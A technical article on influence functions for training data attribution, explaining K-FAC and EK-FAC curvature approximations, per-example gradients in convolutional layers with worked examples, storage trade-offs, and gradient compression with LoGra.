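# Influence functions beyond linear layers: convolutional, normalisation and recurrent layers in gradient-based data attribution

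## Influence functions and why linear layers make them affordable

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training examples had been given less weight or left out. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning. It is one method of training data attribution, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers use it to find mislabelled examples, explain errors caused by a mismatch between training and test data, and identify which documents influenced a language model's answer.

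The direct way to get the same information is to delete the example and train again. This is slow but feasible for one example, but ranking fifty thousand examples requires fifty thousand training runs. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation at the network's existing weights. The calculation takes little compute, largely because of the algebra of linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights.

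### The score

Write θ for the network's parameters, strung out into one long vector, and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Let f(θ) be the quantity of interest on some query, for instance the loss on a test image. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over N examples. Now take a fraction ε of its weight away from one example z. At the new minimum the gradient of the altered objective is again zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

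dθ/dε = (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Setting ε = 1 removes the example entirely, and the chain rule carries the movement of θ over to f:

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This amounts to a single Newton step away from the trained weights. The factor 1/N is the same for every example, so it does not affect how they are ranked.

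The training gradient ∇L gives the direction in which z pulls the weights, and the query gradient ∇f shows which weight changes affect f. H⁻¹ comes between them in the product and scales some directions more than others. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training points. If z pulls in a direction where the rest of the data hardly constrain the weights, removing z moves the weights a long way. A positive score means that removing z raises f, so if f is the query's loss, z is a helpful example.

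For neural networks the working formula differs in the middle term. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, write it as

score = ∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

with every gradient taken at the final weights. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, I the identity matrix and λ a small positive number, the damping.

### Why G replaces H, and what damping does

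The derivation above assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its single minimum. Neural network losses have many minima, and people usually stop training before reaching one, so H can have zero or negative eigenvalues. H has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the estimated weight change along its eigenvector.

Applying the chain rule twice splits H into two parts. The first, G, is the average of JᵀKJ over the training data, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and K is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. The remainder multiplies the loss gradient at the outputs by the second derivatives of the network. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) discards the remainder because it can have eigenvalues of either sign.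 G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, because for any vector v, vᵀGv is then an average of non-negative terms (Jv)ᵀK(Jv). Using G is equivalent to treating the outputs as linear in the parameters near the trained weights. The approximation is best where the model fits its training data well, because the loss gradients in the remainder are then small.

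For the usual classification and regression losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average outer product of a gradient with itself. To compute each gradient, one takes a training input, draws a label from the model's predicted distribution instead of using the true label, and backpropagates the log-probability of the drawn label. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) warns against using the true labels, which produces a different matrix with worse properties.

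G may still have eigenvalues of zero, so damping adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue to make the matrix invertible. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue σ, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient by 1/(σ + λ). If σ is one millionth, the multiplier without damping is a million, and a tiny accidental gradient component in that direction outweighs everything else. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier is just under 100.

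Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that adding λI is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained weights. The score then describes how the network responds to the deletion when its weights are kept near their trained values. How near depends on λ, which has to be tuned. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small convolutional network, and Bae and colleagues used 0.001 in most of their experiments. Setting λ high can make the scores less accurate, because damping suppresses the directions of low curvature, which Wang and colleagues found contribute a large share of the scores' accuracy on two image datasets.

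The remaining problem is the size of G. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has a trillion entries. Inverting the full matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided the inversion with LiSSA, an iterative solver that only multiplies the curvature matrix by vectors. However, each multiplication takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of them for every query.

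### A linear layer's gradient is an outer product

Take a linear layer with weight matrix W, which turns an input vector a into an output s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by way of the i-th output, where it multiplies the j-th input, so its derivative is gᵢaⱼ. Collected into a matrix, these derivatives are

∇L = g aᵀ

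the outer product of g and a. (A bias fits the same scheme if one appends a constant 1 to a.) The two vectors a and g are the input factor and the output-gradient factor, and ordinary backpropagation computes both of them anyway. For the layer with a million weights, the gradient of one example comes down to 2,000 numbers.

Comparing two gradients gets cheaper too. The dot product of g aᵀ with another example's g'a'ᵀ is the sum over all i and j of gᵢaⱼg'ᵢa'ⱼ. The terms in i separate from the terms in j, which leaves

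(a·a')(g·g')

Suppose a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1) for one example, and a' = (0, 1) and g' = (1, 1) for another. The first gradient matrix has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2), and the second has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 0 + 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. Using the factors instead, a·a' = 2 and g·g' = 3 − 1 = 2, and their product is also 4. The saving is negligible in two dimensions, but in the larger layer the factors reduce the work for each pair of examples from a million multiplications to 2,000.

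The dot product of two gradients is the influence score with the curvature matrix set to the identity. With any other curvature matrix, the outer-product form of a linear layer's gradient is useful only if the gradient keeps that form after multiplication by the inverse.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, makes that possible. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. It starts from the outer product. Stack the columns of g aᵀ into one vector and the result is a ⊗ g, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product: every entry of a multiplied by the whole of g. Since G is an average of outer products of such vectors, the part of G that belongs to one layer is

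E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

with E for the average over training inputs and sampled labels. So far this is exact.

Two assumptions do the rest. K-FAC ignores all curvature between layers, so that G becomes a row of separate blocks along the diagonal, one for each layer. Within a block it treats inputs and output gradients as statistically independent, so that the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

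E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S

A has one row and one column per input, and S has one of each per output. For the million-weight layer, they hold two million numbers in total, compared with a trillion in the full matrix. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so applying the inverse to a gradient matrix V means computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹, which takes two ordinary matrix multiplications.

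If V is itself an outer product, the score keeps its two-factor form, and without damping the layer contributes (aᵀA⁻¹a')(gᵀS⁻¹g'). For the vectors in the earlier example, with A = diag(1, 4) and S = diag(2, 1), the input part is 2/4 = 0.5 and the output part is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, so the contribution falls from 4 to 0.25. The two examples were similar mainly in a direction where inputs are large across the whole dataset, and multiplying by A⁻¹ reduces the weight of that direction.

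The assumption about layers also makes the total score a sum of one term per layer, so we can consider each type of layer separately.

Independence within a layer is harder to defend, and it can fail even in a layer with one input and one output. If a = 1 and g = 2 half the time, and a = 2 and g = 1 the other half, the true curvature is the average of (ag)², which is 4. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², both 2.5, which gives 6.25.

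EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, fixes part of this problem. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, which are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and S, but replaces the eigenvalues that K-FAC implies. To get each new eigenvalue, it projects the gradients of individual examples onto the corresponding eigenvector and averages the squares. There is only one eigenvalue per weight in the layer, so storing them all is feasible, and according to *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, fitting them takes one extra pass over the data. In the one-weight layer, the correction recovers 4 exactly. In a real layer, the eigenvectors may also be inaccurate, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

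Damping is easy to add in these coordinates. One rotates the gradient into the eigenbasis, divides each entry by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates back. This turns the query gradient from an outer product into a full matrix Q, but its inner product with a training example's gradient can still be computed from that gradient's factors, as gᵀQa. Grosse and colleagues found that they could compress Q to rank 32 with negligible error.

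Their paper made EK-FAC the usual choice for large models. They computed influence scores for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest model in earlier work had 300 million, and matched the accuracy of LiSSA in a small fraction of the time. Fitting the factors takes a lot of compute but is done only once per model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which proposes a competing method, uses EK-FAC to represent the state of the art and finds it most efficient when many queries use the same fit. EK-FAC also needs extra memory because, for a square layer, it stores three more matrices the size of the weights.

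Grosse and colleagues applied this only to the transformer's multilayer perceptron layers, which are linear layers with a nonlinearity between them. They held the attention weights, embeddings and layer normalisation fixed, and they acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence.

### Testing the scores

The natural way to test an influence estimate is to remove the training example, retrain, and compare the actual change in loss with the predicted one. Koh and Liang did this with a convolutional network of 2,616 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This is a good result, but the test was lenient because they retrained from the existing weights rather than from scratch.

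Influence scores agree much worse with retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues compared the two for five networks on MNIST and found rank correlations close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.12. The same scores had correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the effects of a more restrained kind of removal, which starts from the trained weights and raises the loss on the deleted example while penalising any change in the weights or in the predictions on the training data. They conclude that influence functions answer this more local question accurately.

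But part of the failure comes from the test itself. Two training runs on identical data produce different networks because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Deleting one example out of thousands usually changes the output by much less than this variation between runs. Suppose the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the deletion shifts it by 0.001. Averaging 2,500 runs reduces the standard error to 0.001, which is still as large as the effect. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) states that the number of models needed to measure one example's effect to within σ grows as 1/σ², and that measuring the effect of every training example multiplies this number by the number of examples.

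*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that leave-one-out scores from two training runs that differed only in initialisation, data order or batch size had average correlations below 0.15. An attribution method could therefore hardly be expected to predict the scores from a single run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that individual examples nevertheless have a real effect. For a small network on a regression dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual single-example effects was close to zero at first but emerged after averaging over a very large number of seeds.

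Most recent work therefore removes many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this with random subsets of the training data; Wang and colleagues use 100 subsets, each containing half of the data. Researchers retrain the model on each subset with several random seeds and average the query's output over the seeds. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the influence scores of the examples left out. (Wang and colleagues sum over the examples kept, which gives the same ranking once the sign is reversed.) The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over a set of queries. A value of 1 means the method orders the subsets exactly as retraining does, and 0 means its ordering is no better than chance.

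Dropping half the data changes the output far more than dropping one example, so fewer runs are needed to detect the effect. It still takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models to get their ground truth for GPT-2, which is small by present standards. Dropping half the data is also far from the infinitesimal change that justifies the influence formula, and Bae and colleagues found that the error from linearising grows sharply as more examples are removed. LDS partly avoids this problem by comparing only ranks, so getting every magnitude wrong by the same factor doesn't lower a method's score.

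### Layers that are not linear layers

Everything so far relied on a layer that receives one vector per example and multiplies it by a matrix. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, restrict their fifty-page tutorial to this case because, they say, covering every variation quickly becomes daunting. Many networks contain other kinds of layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to the patch at each location in an image. A normalisation layer shifts and rescales its inputs to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. A recurrent layer reads a sequence one step at a time, applying the same weights at every step to the new input and to its own previous state.

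For convolutional, normalisation and recurrent layers, the first step is to compute the exact gradient of each example. Influence scores need these gradients separately, but training code normally returns only their average over a batch. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and the loss gradient g at its output, both of which are already computed during training. When the same weights act at many positions of one example, the gradient is a sum of such outer products, and whether it remains easy to compute depends on the number of positions and the shape of the layer. Unfolding makes this sum explicit by rewriting a convolution as a linear layer applied to every patch of the input.

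Compression also matters, because training gradients must be either stored or recomputed. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of how far attribution methods scale, describes this as a separate bottleneck that remains after the curvature problem is solved. A single outer product is already small when stored as its two factors, but a sum of several hundred may take more room as factors than as the full matrix.

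The curvature approximation also needs rechecking for other layers, because K-FAC's derivation assumes that each example's weight gradient is a single outer product. When a layer shares weights across positions, K-FAC needs further assumptions about how the positions relate, and a learned scale in a normalisation layer has no weight matrix to factorise.

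## Convolutional layers: the exact gradient of one example

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, its kernel, at every location of an image. Each pixel holds one number per channel, with three channels in a colour photograph and often hundreds deeper in a network. A 3×3 kernel over 64 channels covers 576 numbers at a time. If the layer has 128 output channels, it multiplies those 576 numbers by a 128×576 matrix and repeats this with the same matrix at every location. A convolution is therefore a linear layer that runs many times on one example. Its exact gradient is still easy to write down, but it lacks the compact form that makes linear layers efficient to handle.

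### Unfolding

Flattening the patch of input under the kernel at output position t gives a vector a_t, and the output at that position is s_t = W a_t, as in a linear layer. The input size N_i is the number of input channels times the kernel's height and width, the output size N_o is the number of output channels, and the number of output positions T is the output's height times its width.

Dangel (2023), in *Convolutions and More as Einsum*, writes the whole layer as one product of W with a matrix whose columns are the T patches. This is called unfolding, or im2col in most code. It takes a lot of memory because neighbouring patches overlap. When a 3×3 kernel moves one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border appears in nine patches. Dangel instead records in small arrays of zeros and ones which pixel meets which kernel weight at which position, then multiplies everything together,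 which gives the same result without building the large matrix.

The weights affect the loss through all T outputs, and the chain rule adds up the contributions. Each contribution is the outer product from the linear case, so

∇L = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ

where g_t is the loss gradient at output position t. This is exact. But a sum of outer products is generally not an outer product itself, and its rank can be as high as the smallest of T, N_i and N_o.

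A one-dimensional case is small enough to do by hand. Let the input be (1, 2, 3), with one channel, and let the kernel have width 2. The patches are (1, 2) and (2, 3), so T = 2. If the loss gradients at the two outputs are 1 and −1, the kernel's gradient is

1·(1, 2) − 1·(2, 3) = (−1, −1)

We can check this with kernel weights w₁ and w₂. The outputs are w₁ + 2w₂ and 2w₁ + 3w₂. If the loss is the first output minus the second, it has the output gradients we assumed. It simplifies to −w₁ − w₂, whose gradient is also (−1, −1).

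Taking a single outer product of the summed patches and the summed output gradients gives the wrong gradient, because it also pairs the patch at each position with the output gradient at the other. Here the patches sum to (3, 5) and the output gradients to 0, so the product is (0, 0). The cross terms come to (2, 3) − (1, 2) = (1, 1), which cancels the true gradient. An influence score computed from this product would give the example no influence through this layer.

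### The dot product becomes a double sum

For two examples in a linear layer, the dot product of the gradients was (a·a')(g·g'). With a sum on each side, every outer product of the first example meets every outer product of the second:

⟨∇L, ∇L'⟩ = Σ_t Σ_s (a_t·a'_s)(g_t·g'_s)

Here t runs over the positions of the first example and s over those of the second. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for the convolutions in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When K-FAC's inverse curvature is placed between the two gradients, a_tᵀA⁻¹a'_s and g_tᵀS⁻¹g'_s replace the two dot products in the double sum.

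Suppose a second input (0, 1, 1) has output gradients 2 and 1. Its patches are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its kernel gradient is 2·(0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 3), and the dot product with (−1, −1) is −4. The double sum has four terms, 2·2 + 3·1 − 3·2 − 5·1, and also gives −4. Keeping only the two terms with t = s would give −1. The other pairs matter because the same kernel is applied at every position, so an edge in the top left corner of one image and a similar edge in the bottom right of another change the same weights.

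There are T² pairs, and each takes about N_i + N_o multiplications. In the layer with 64 input and 128 output channels, an output of 32×32 pixels gives T = 1,024, so one dot product requires about a million pairs and 738 million multiplications. Doubling the height and width of the image multiplies both numbers by sixteen.

Alternatively, one can add up the outer products first and store the result as a full matrix. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software library of that name, calls this the materialised gradient and the collection of a_t and g_t the factorised one. In the same layer, materialising takes about 75 million multiplications per example, and each dot product then takes only 73,728. Constructing two matrices and taking their dot product therefore takes about 151 million multiplications, so even a single comparison takes fewer multiplications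 with full matrices here.

If only the query is a full matrix Q, as it is after damped EK-FAC, the score is Σ_t g_tᵀQa_t. The number of multiplications grows with T, not T². This form still needs about as many multiplications as materialising the training gradient, and repeats them for each new query, so its main advantage is lower memory use. Each term also belongs to one position, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues use the terms to show which tokens of a training text account for its score. The same algebra would divide an image's score among its locations.

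### Which form takes less room

The factors consist of T vectors of length N_i and T of length N_o, so they take T(N_i + N_o) numbers. The full matrix takes N_iN_o. The factors are therefore smaller only when

T < N_iN_o / (N_i + N_o)

In a linear layer that receives one vector per example, T is 1 and the factors are almost always smaller than the full gradient. Convolutional layers fall on both sides of the threshold, often within one network. The three layers below all have 3×3 kernels.

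| Layer | T | N_i | N_o | Threshold for T | Numbers in the factors | Numbers in the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 64 to 128 channels, 32×32 outputs | 1,024 | 576 | 128 | 105 | 720,896 | 73,728 |
| Middle: 256 to 256 channels, 8×8 outputs | 64 | 2,304 | 256 | 230 | 163,840 | 589,824 |
| Late: 512 to 512 channels, 4×4 outputs | 16 | 4,608 | 512 | 461 | 81,920 | 2,359,296 |

In the early layer, the factors are almost ten times larger than the gradient they represent. The copying done in unfolding explains only part of this, since storing the original 32×32 input and unfolding it later would still take 196,608 numbers, including the output gradients. In the late layer, the factors are 29 times smaller than the full matrix. This reversal is typical of image classifiers, whose feature maps shrink with depth while the number of channels grows.

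For 50,000 training images at four bytes per number, storing the full gradients of both the early and the late layer would take about 487 gigabytes, and storing both in factorised form would take about 161. Choosing the smaller form for each layer reduces the total to 31 gigabytes without any approximation, though that is still a lot for two layers.

The form that takes less storage is not always faster to compute with. In the middle layer, a factorised dot product takes about 10 million multiplications. Building the full matrix takes 38 million per example, after which each dot product takes 0.6 million. For a single pair of examples, the factors therefore take far fewer multiplications. Comparing 32 examples with 32 others involves 1,024 pairs, for which the factors take about 10.7 billion multiplications and the full matrices about 3 billion, because each matrix is built once and reused.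 In the late layer, the factors take fewer multiplications for any number of comparisons, because each factorised dot product takes fewer than one between full matrices.

dattri-LLM makes this choice automatically. For each layer and each operation, it estimates the number of arithmetic operations by both routes and takes the cheaper one, while for gradients that it saves to disk it follows the storage threshold. Liu, Zhou and colleagues call this routing, and it doesn't change the scores except for rounding error. They tested it on Pythia-410M, a small language model, with texts of 32 to 2,048 tokens. Routing was never more than about 2.8% slower than the better of the two fixed choices. Always materialising took 16 to 50% longer on texts of up to 512 tokens, and at 32 tokens it used 4.8 times as much memory. Always factorising took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

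These gains in time are modest. In a language model, though, T is the length of the text, so it is the same in every layer. In a convolutional network, T can fall from a thousand in the first layers to sixteen in the last, so a single fixed choice will be badly wrong for some layers. Routing would probably help more there, but the experiment did not include a convolutional network.

### Strides, groups and other variants

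Real convolutions have several options, and most of them only change which numbers enter a patch. Stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. Dilation is the spacing between the pixels that it covers at one position, and padding adds zeros around the border. Along one dimension, Dangel gives the input pixel that meets kernel weight k at output position o as

i = 1 + (o − 1)·stride + (k − 1)·dilation − padding

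A larger stride lowers T, while dilation does not change the patch size N_i. With the correct patches, the gradient is the same sum as before.

One can also compute that sum without unfolding anything. Rochette, Manoel and Tramel (2019) point out in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the kernel's gradient is itself a convolution of the layer's input with its output gradients, in which the stride and the dilation trade places. For example, a kernel of width 2 moving with stride 2 over the input (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) sees the patches (1, 2) and (3, 4). If the output gradients are 1 and −1, the kernel gradient is (1, 2) − (3, 4) = (−2, −2). Sliding the output gradients over the input with a dilation of 2 subtracts from each number the one two places to its right, which gives (−2, −2, −2). The third entry appears because the stride left the last input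 pixel unused. One discards it because it corresponds to no kernel weight.

A grouped convolution splits the channels into groups, each with its own kernel. Each group is a smaller convolution, and the layer's gradient is the collection of the groups' gradients. Splitting a layer into G groups divides N_i and N_o by G, which also divides the storage threshold by G. With four groups, the early layer's threshold drops from 105 to 26. In the extreme case, a depthwise convolution, each channel has a single filter of its own. A 3×3 kernel then has N_i = 9 and N_o = 1, so the threshold is 0.9. Since T is at least 1, the full gradient, with nine numbers per channel, always takes less storage than its factors.

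A 1×1 convolution needs no unfolding, because each patch is a single pixel's channels. It is the same as a linear layer applied to every token of a text, with pixels in place of tokens. T can still be large, so it counts as a linear layer only in the sense that its patches don't overlap.

As in linear layers, appending a constant 1 to every patch accounts for the bias. This adds a column to the gradient equal to the sum of the output gradients over all positions. In the first worked case, the output gradients were 1 and −1, so the bias gradient is 0.

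Transposed convolutions, which appear in networks that enlarge images, are the exception to that treatment of biases. Each input pixel contributes a kernel-shaped patch to the output, and the layer adds up the patches where they overlap. Liu, Serrà and colleagues show that the two factors therefore exchange roles. The sum runs over input positions, the input factor is the channels of one pixel, and the output-gradient factor is a whole patch of the output gradient.

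For example, the input (1, 2) and a kernel (w₁, w₂) with stride 1 produce the outputs w₁, 2w₁ + w₂ and 2w₂. If the output gradients are 1, 3 and −1, their patches are (1, 3) and (3, −1), and the kernel gradient is 1·(1, 3) + 2·(3, −1) = (7, 1). The bias is added once to each output, so its gradient is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Appending a constant to each input pixel would instead sum the patches to (4, 2), which has two entries rather than one and counts the middle output twice. Liu, Serrà and colleagues therefore keep the bias as a separate block of parameters.

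### Where the methods came from

Most of these methods come from outside data attribution. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, wanted the norm of each example's gradient so that training could sample examples with large gradients more often. For a linear layer with one vector per example, the squared norm is the product of the squared lengths of the layer's input a and its output gradient g. The extra work is proportional to the layer's width, while the work of backpropagation is proportional to the width squared. Goodfellow also noted that using the norms to rescale each example's output gradients, then repeating only the last step of backpropagation, gives the sum of the rescaled gradients.

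Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained weights. It scales down any example's gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed bound, then adds noise to the sum of the gradients. Every training step therefore requires the norm of every example's gradient.

Applying Goodfellow's formula at each position of a convolution and adding the results does not give the squared norm of the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, the squared lengths of the patches are 5 and 13 and the squared output gradients are both 1, so the products sum to 18. The true gradient, (−1, −1), has squared norm 2. The sum again leaves out the cross terms between positions, which contribute −16.

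Rochette and colleagues avoided the problem by materialising the gradients, using the convolution described above. No standard routine performs a separate convolution for each example in a batch, so they rearranged the batch as one large example in which each original example forms its own channel group. A single call to an ordinary grouped convolution then returns all the gradients. They compared this method with running the examples one at a time and with processing them in parallel using copies of the model that share weights.

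Rochette and colleagues timed 20 batches of 16 images on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds, processing the images one at a time took 30, their method took 2.0, and the copies took 3.1. On the larger VGG16, with batches of 8, the copies were faster, at 4.6 seconds against 5.6 for their method. Both methods are far faster than processing images one at a time, but neither is always faster than the other, and batch size and kernel size also affected the comparison.

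*Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) returns to ghost clipping, which computes the norm of each example's gradient without forming the gradient itself. Earlier work had extended ghost clipping from Goodfellow's single vectors to sequences of text. For a convolution, the squared norm is the double sum with the example paired with itself. The method forms one T×T table of dot products between patches and another of dot products between output gradients, multiplies the tables entry by entry, and sums the results. A second backward pass, with each example's loss multiplied by its scaling factor, then produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

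The two tables hold 2T² numbers, which is far too many in early layers. On full-size photographs, the first layer of VGG-11 has 224×224 output positions, so the tables take 5 billion numbers per image, compared with about 1,700 for the gradient itself. Bu and colleagues therefore use the tables only in layers where 2T² < N_iN_o, a method they call mixed ghost clipping. On VGG-11, it uses the full gradient in the first five convolutional layers and the tables in the rest of the network.

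Summed over all layers, using only the tables would take 5.3 billion numbers per image, using only the gradients 133 million, and choosing between them layer by layer 3.4 million. Most of the saving over the gradients comes from the three fully connected layers at the end, where T is 1 and Goodfellow's formula would have been enough. In the convolutional layers, choosing layer by layer reduces the count from about 9 million to 3.4 million.

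The method trained VGG-19 on the small images of CIFAR-10 three times faster than the 2022 version of Opacus, a widely used library for private training, and allowed batches 18 times larger. Ghost clipping without the layerwise choice ran out of memory on full-size photographs, even with 25 images per batch, for every network Bu and colleagues tried except AlexNet.

This rule differs from the storage threshold because Bu and colleagues count only the additional memory needed to compute a norm, since the factors are already in memory during a backward pass. For example, the sixth convolutional layer of VGG-11 has 512 input and 512 output channels and 28×28 outputs, so T = 784. The tables take 1.2 million numbers and the gradient 2.4 million, so the rule favours the tables. But storing the factors takes less space than storing the gradient only when T is below 461, so the full matrix is the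 smaller option for keeping this layer's gradient on disk.

Attribution often requires storing each example's gradient, because new queries may arrive much later. Private training needs only one norm per example and one sum per batch, so it can then discard the per-example gradients. Its methods compute an exact gradient efficiently and allow a choice of form, but they don't solve the problem of storing fifty thousand gradients.

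### Library support

dattri-LLM brings these pieces together for attribution. For each supported type of layer it has an unfolding map, a rule that arranges the layer's parameters as a matrix and produces the vectors a_t and g_t. The supported types include ordinary and transposed convolutions in one, two and three dimensions, as well as linear and embedding layers and several kinds of normalisation layer. Since the gradients of convolutional and linear layers have the same form after unfolding, one implementation of the dot product or of K-FAC serves both. The library collects the factors during an ordinary backward pass, so the user does not have to rewrite the training code.

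For any other type of layer, the library uses the gradient that PyTorch computes for the whole batch. This gradient combines all the examples in the batch, so the user can only get the gradient of one example by processing examples one at a time, in the slow loop that Rochette and colleagues timed.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also compare their library with three others for large-scale attribution. By their account, LogIX and Bergson do not choose between the two forms based on efficiency. Kronfluence, which implements K-FAC and EK-FAC, does estimate efficiency but always builds full gradients for the queries. The convolutional formulas are exact and easy to check by hand, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran all their speed and accuracy tests on language models, so the library's speed on a large image network is still unmeasured.

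## Convolutional layers: compressing the gradient

Storing the exact gradients of 50,000 images took 31 gigabytes for just two convolutional layers, even with each layer's gradients in whichever form was smaller. Discarding the training gradients and recomputing them for every new batch of queries avoids this storage, but requires a pass over the whole training set each time. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that EK-FAC, used this way on an 8-billion-parameter language model, would take 11,300 GPU-hours to score a billion tokens of text against 256 queries. If the gradients are small enough to store, later queries can skip the pass over the training set.

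The usual way to shrink the gradients is a random projection, which multiplies a gradient of n entries by a k×n matrix P of random numbers, where k is far smaller than n. The result has only k entries. If the entries of P have mean 0 and variance 1/k, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average, and the random error falls as k grows. The curvature matrix also shrinks, from n×n to k×k. But P itself can be enormous. Choe and colleagues estimate that it would take up 128 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and a k of about 4,000.

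### Projecting the two factors

Their method, LoGra, never builds P. It uses one small random matrix P_i with k_i rows for the input factor and another, P_o with k_o rows, for the output-gradient factor. In a linear layer that receives one vector per example,

P_o (g aᵀ) P_iᵀ = (P_o g)(P_i a)ᵀ

The left side projects the full gradient, and the right side gets the same matrix from two short vectors. This is still a random projection of the whole layer's gradient, with a projection matrix of the form P_i ⊗ P_o. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets of small matrices take up about one gigabyte.

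A convolution's gradient is a sum of outer products, and matrix multiplication distributes over sums:

P_o (Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ) P_iᵀ = Σ_t (P_o g_t)(P_i a_t)ᵀ

Projecting the patches first gives exactly the same result as projecting the finished gradient, so a convolution adds no error beyond that of the projection itself. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the patches were (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the output gradients were 1 and −1. Projecting the patches with the single row (1, 1) gives 3 and 5, and weighting these by the output gradients gives 3 − 5 = −2. Projecting the finished gradient (−1, −1) with the same row also gives −2.

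The input doesn't need to be unfolded. Each row of P_i has as many entries as a kernel, so applying P_i to every patch is a convolution with k_i random kernels. P_o mixes the channels at each position separately, so it is a 1×1 convolution.

This fits how Choe and colleagues implement LoGra. They add a side branch with an encoder built from P_i, a bottleneck whose weights are all zero, and a decoder built from P_o. Because the bottleneck's weights are zero, the branch doesn't change the network's output, but the gradient with respect to those weights is exactly the projected gradient, which ordinary automatic differentiation can compute. For a convolutional layer, the encoder becomes the random convolution, and the bottleneck and decoder become 1×1 convolutions.

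Choe and colleagues describe both linear and convolutional layers as matrix multiplications. They tested LoGra on ResNet-9, a small convolutional image classifier, with k_i = k_o = 128, and it agreed with retraining almost as well as EK-FAC did.

### Which layers shrink

The table shows a 64×64 projection applied to the three layers compared earlier and to a typical first layer, which has 27 inputs (a 3×3 kernel over three colour channels) and 64 outputs. The last two columns give the number of multiplications per example.

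| Layer | T | Numbers in the full gradient | Numbers after projection | Building the full gradient | Projecting the factors and building the small gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 3 to 64 channels | 1,024 | 1,728 | 4,096 | 1.8 million | 10.2 million |
| Early: 64 to 128 channels | 1,024 | 73,728 | 4,096 | 75.5 million | 50.3 million |
| Middle: 256 to 256 channels | 64 | 589,824 | 4,096 | 37.7 million | 10.7 million |
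| Late: 512 to 512 channels | 16 | 2,359,296 | 4,096 | 37.7 million | 5.3 million |

The late layer's gradient becomes 576 times smaller. The first layer's becomes more than twice as large and takes more computation to produce, without adding information. For such a layer, it is better to skip the projection or project only the output side.

A 1×1 convolution from 64 to 128 channels has only 8,192 weights, so whether projection compresses its gradient depends on the projection size. The 64×64 projection halves the gradient's size, while the 128×128 projection used on ResNet-9 doubles it. Anyone applying a projection size chosen for the wide layers of a language model to an image network therefore needs to check it for each layer first.

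LoGra can reduce storage much more than computation. In the early layer, it multiplies by P_i and P_o at each of the 1,024 positions, so computation falls by only a third. For the early and late layers together, the stored gradients of 50,000 images take 1.6 gigabytes instead of 31.

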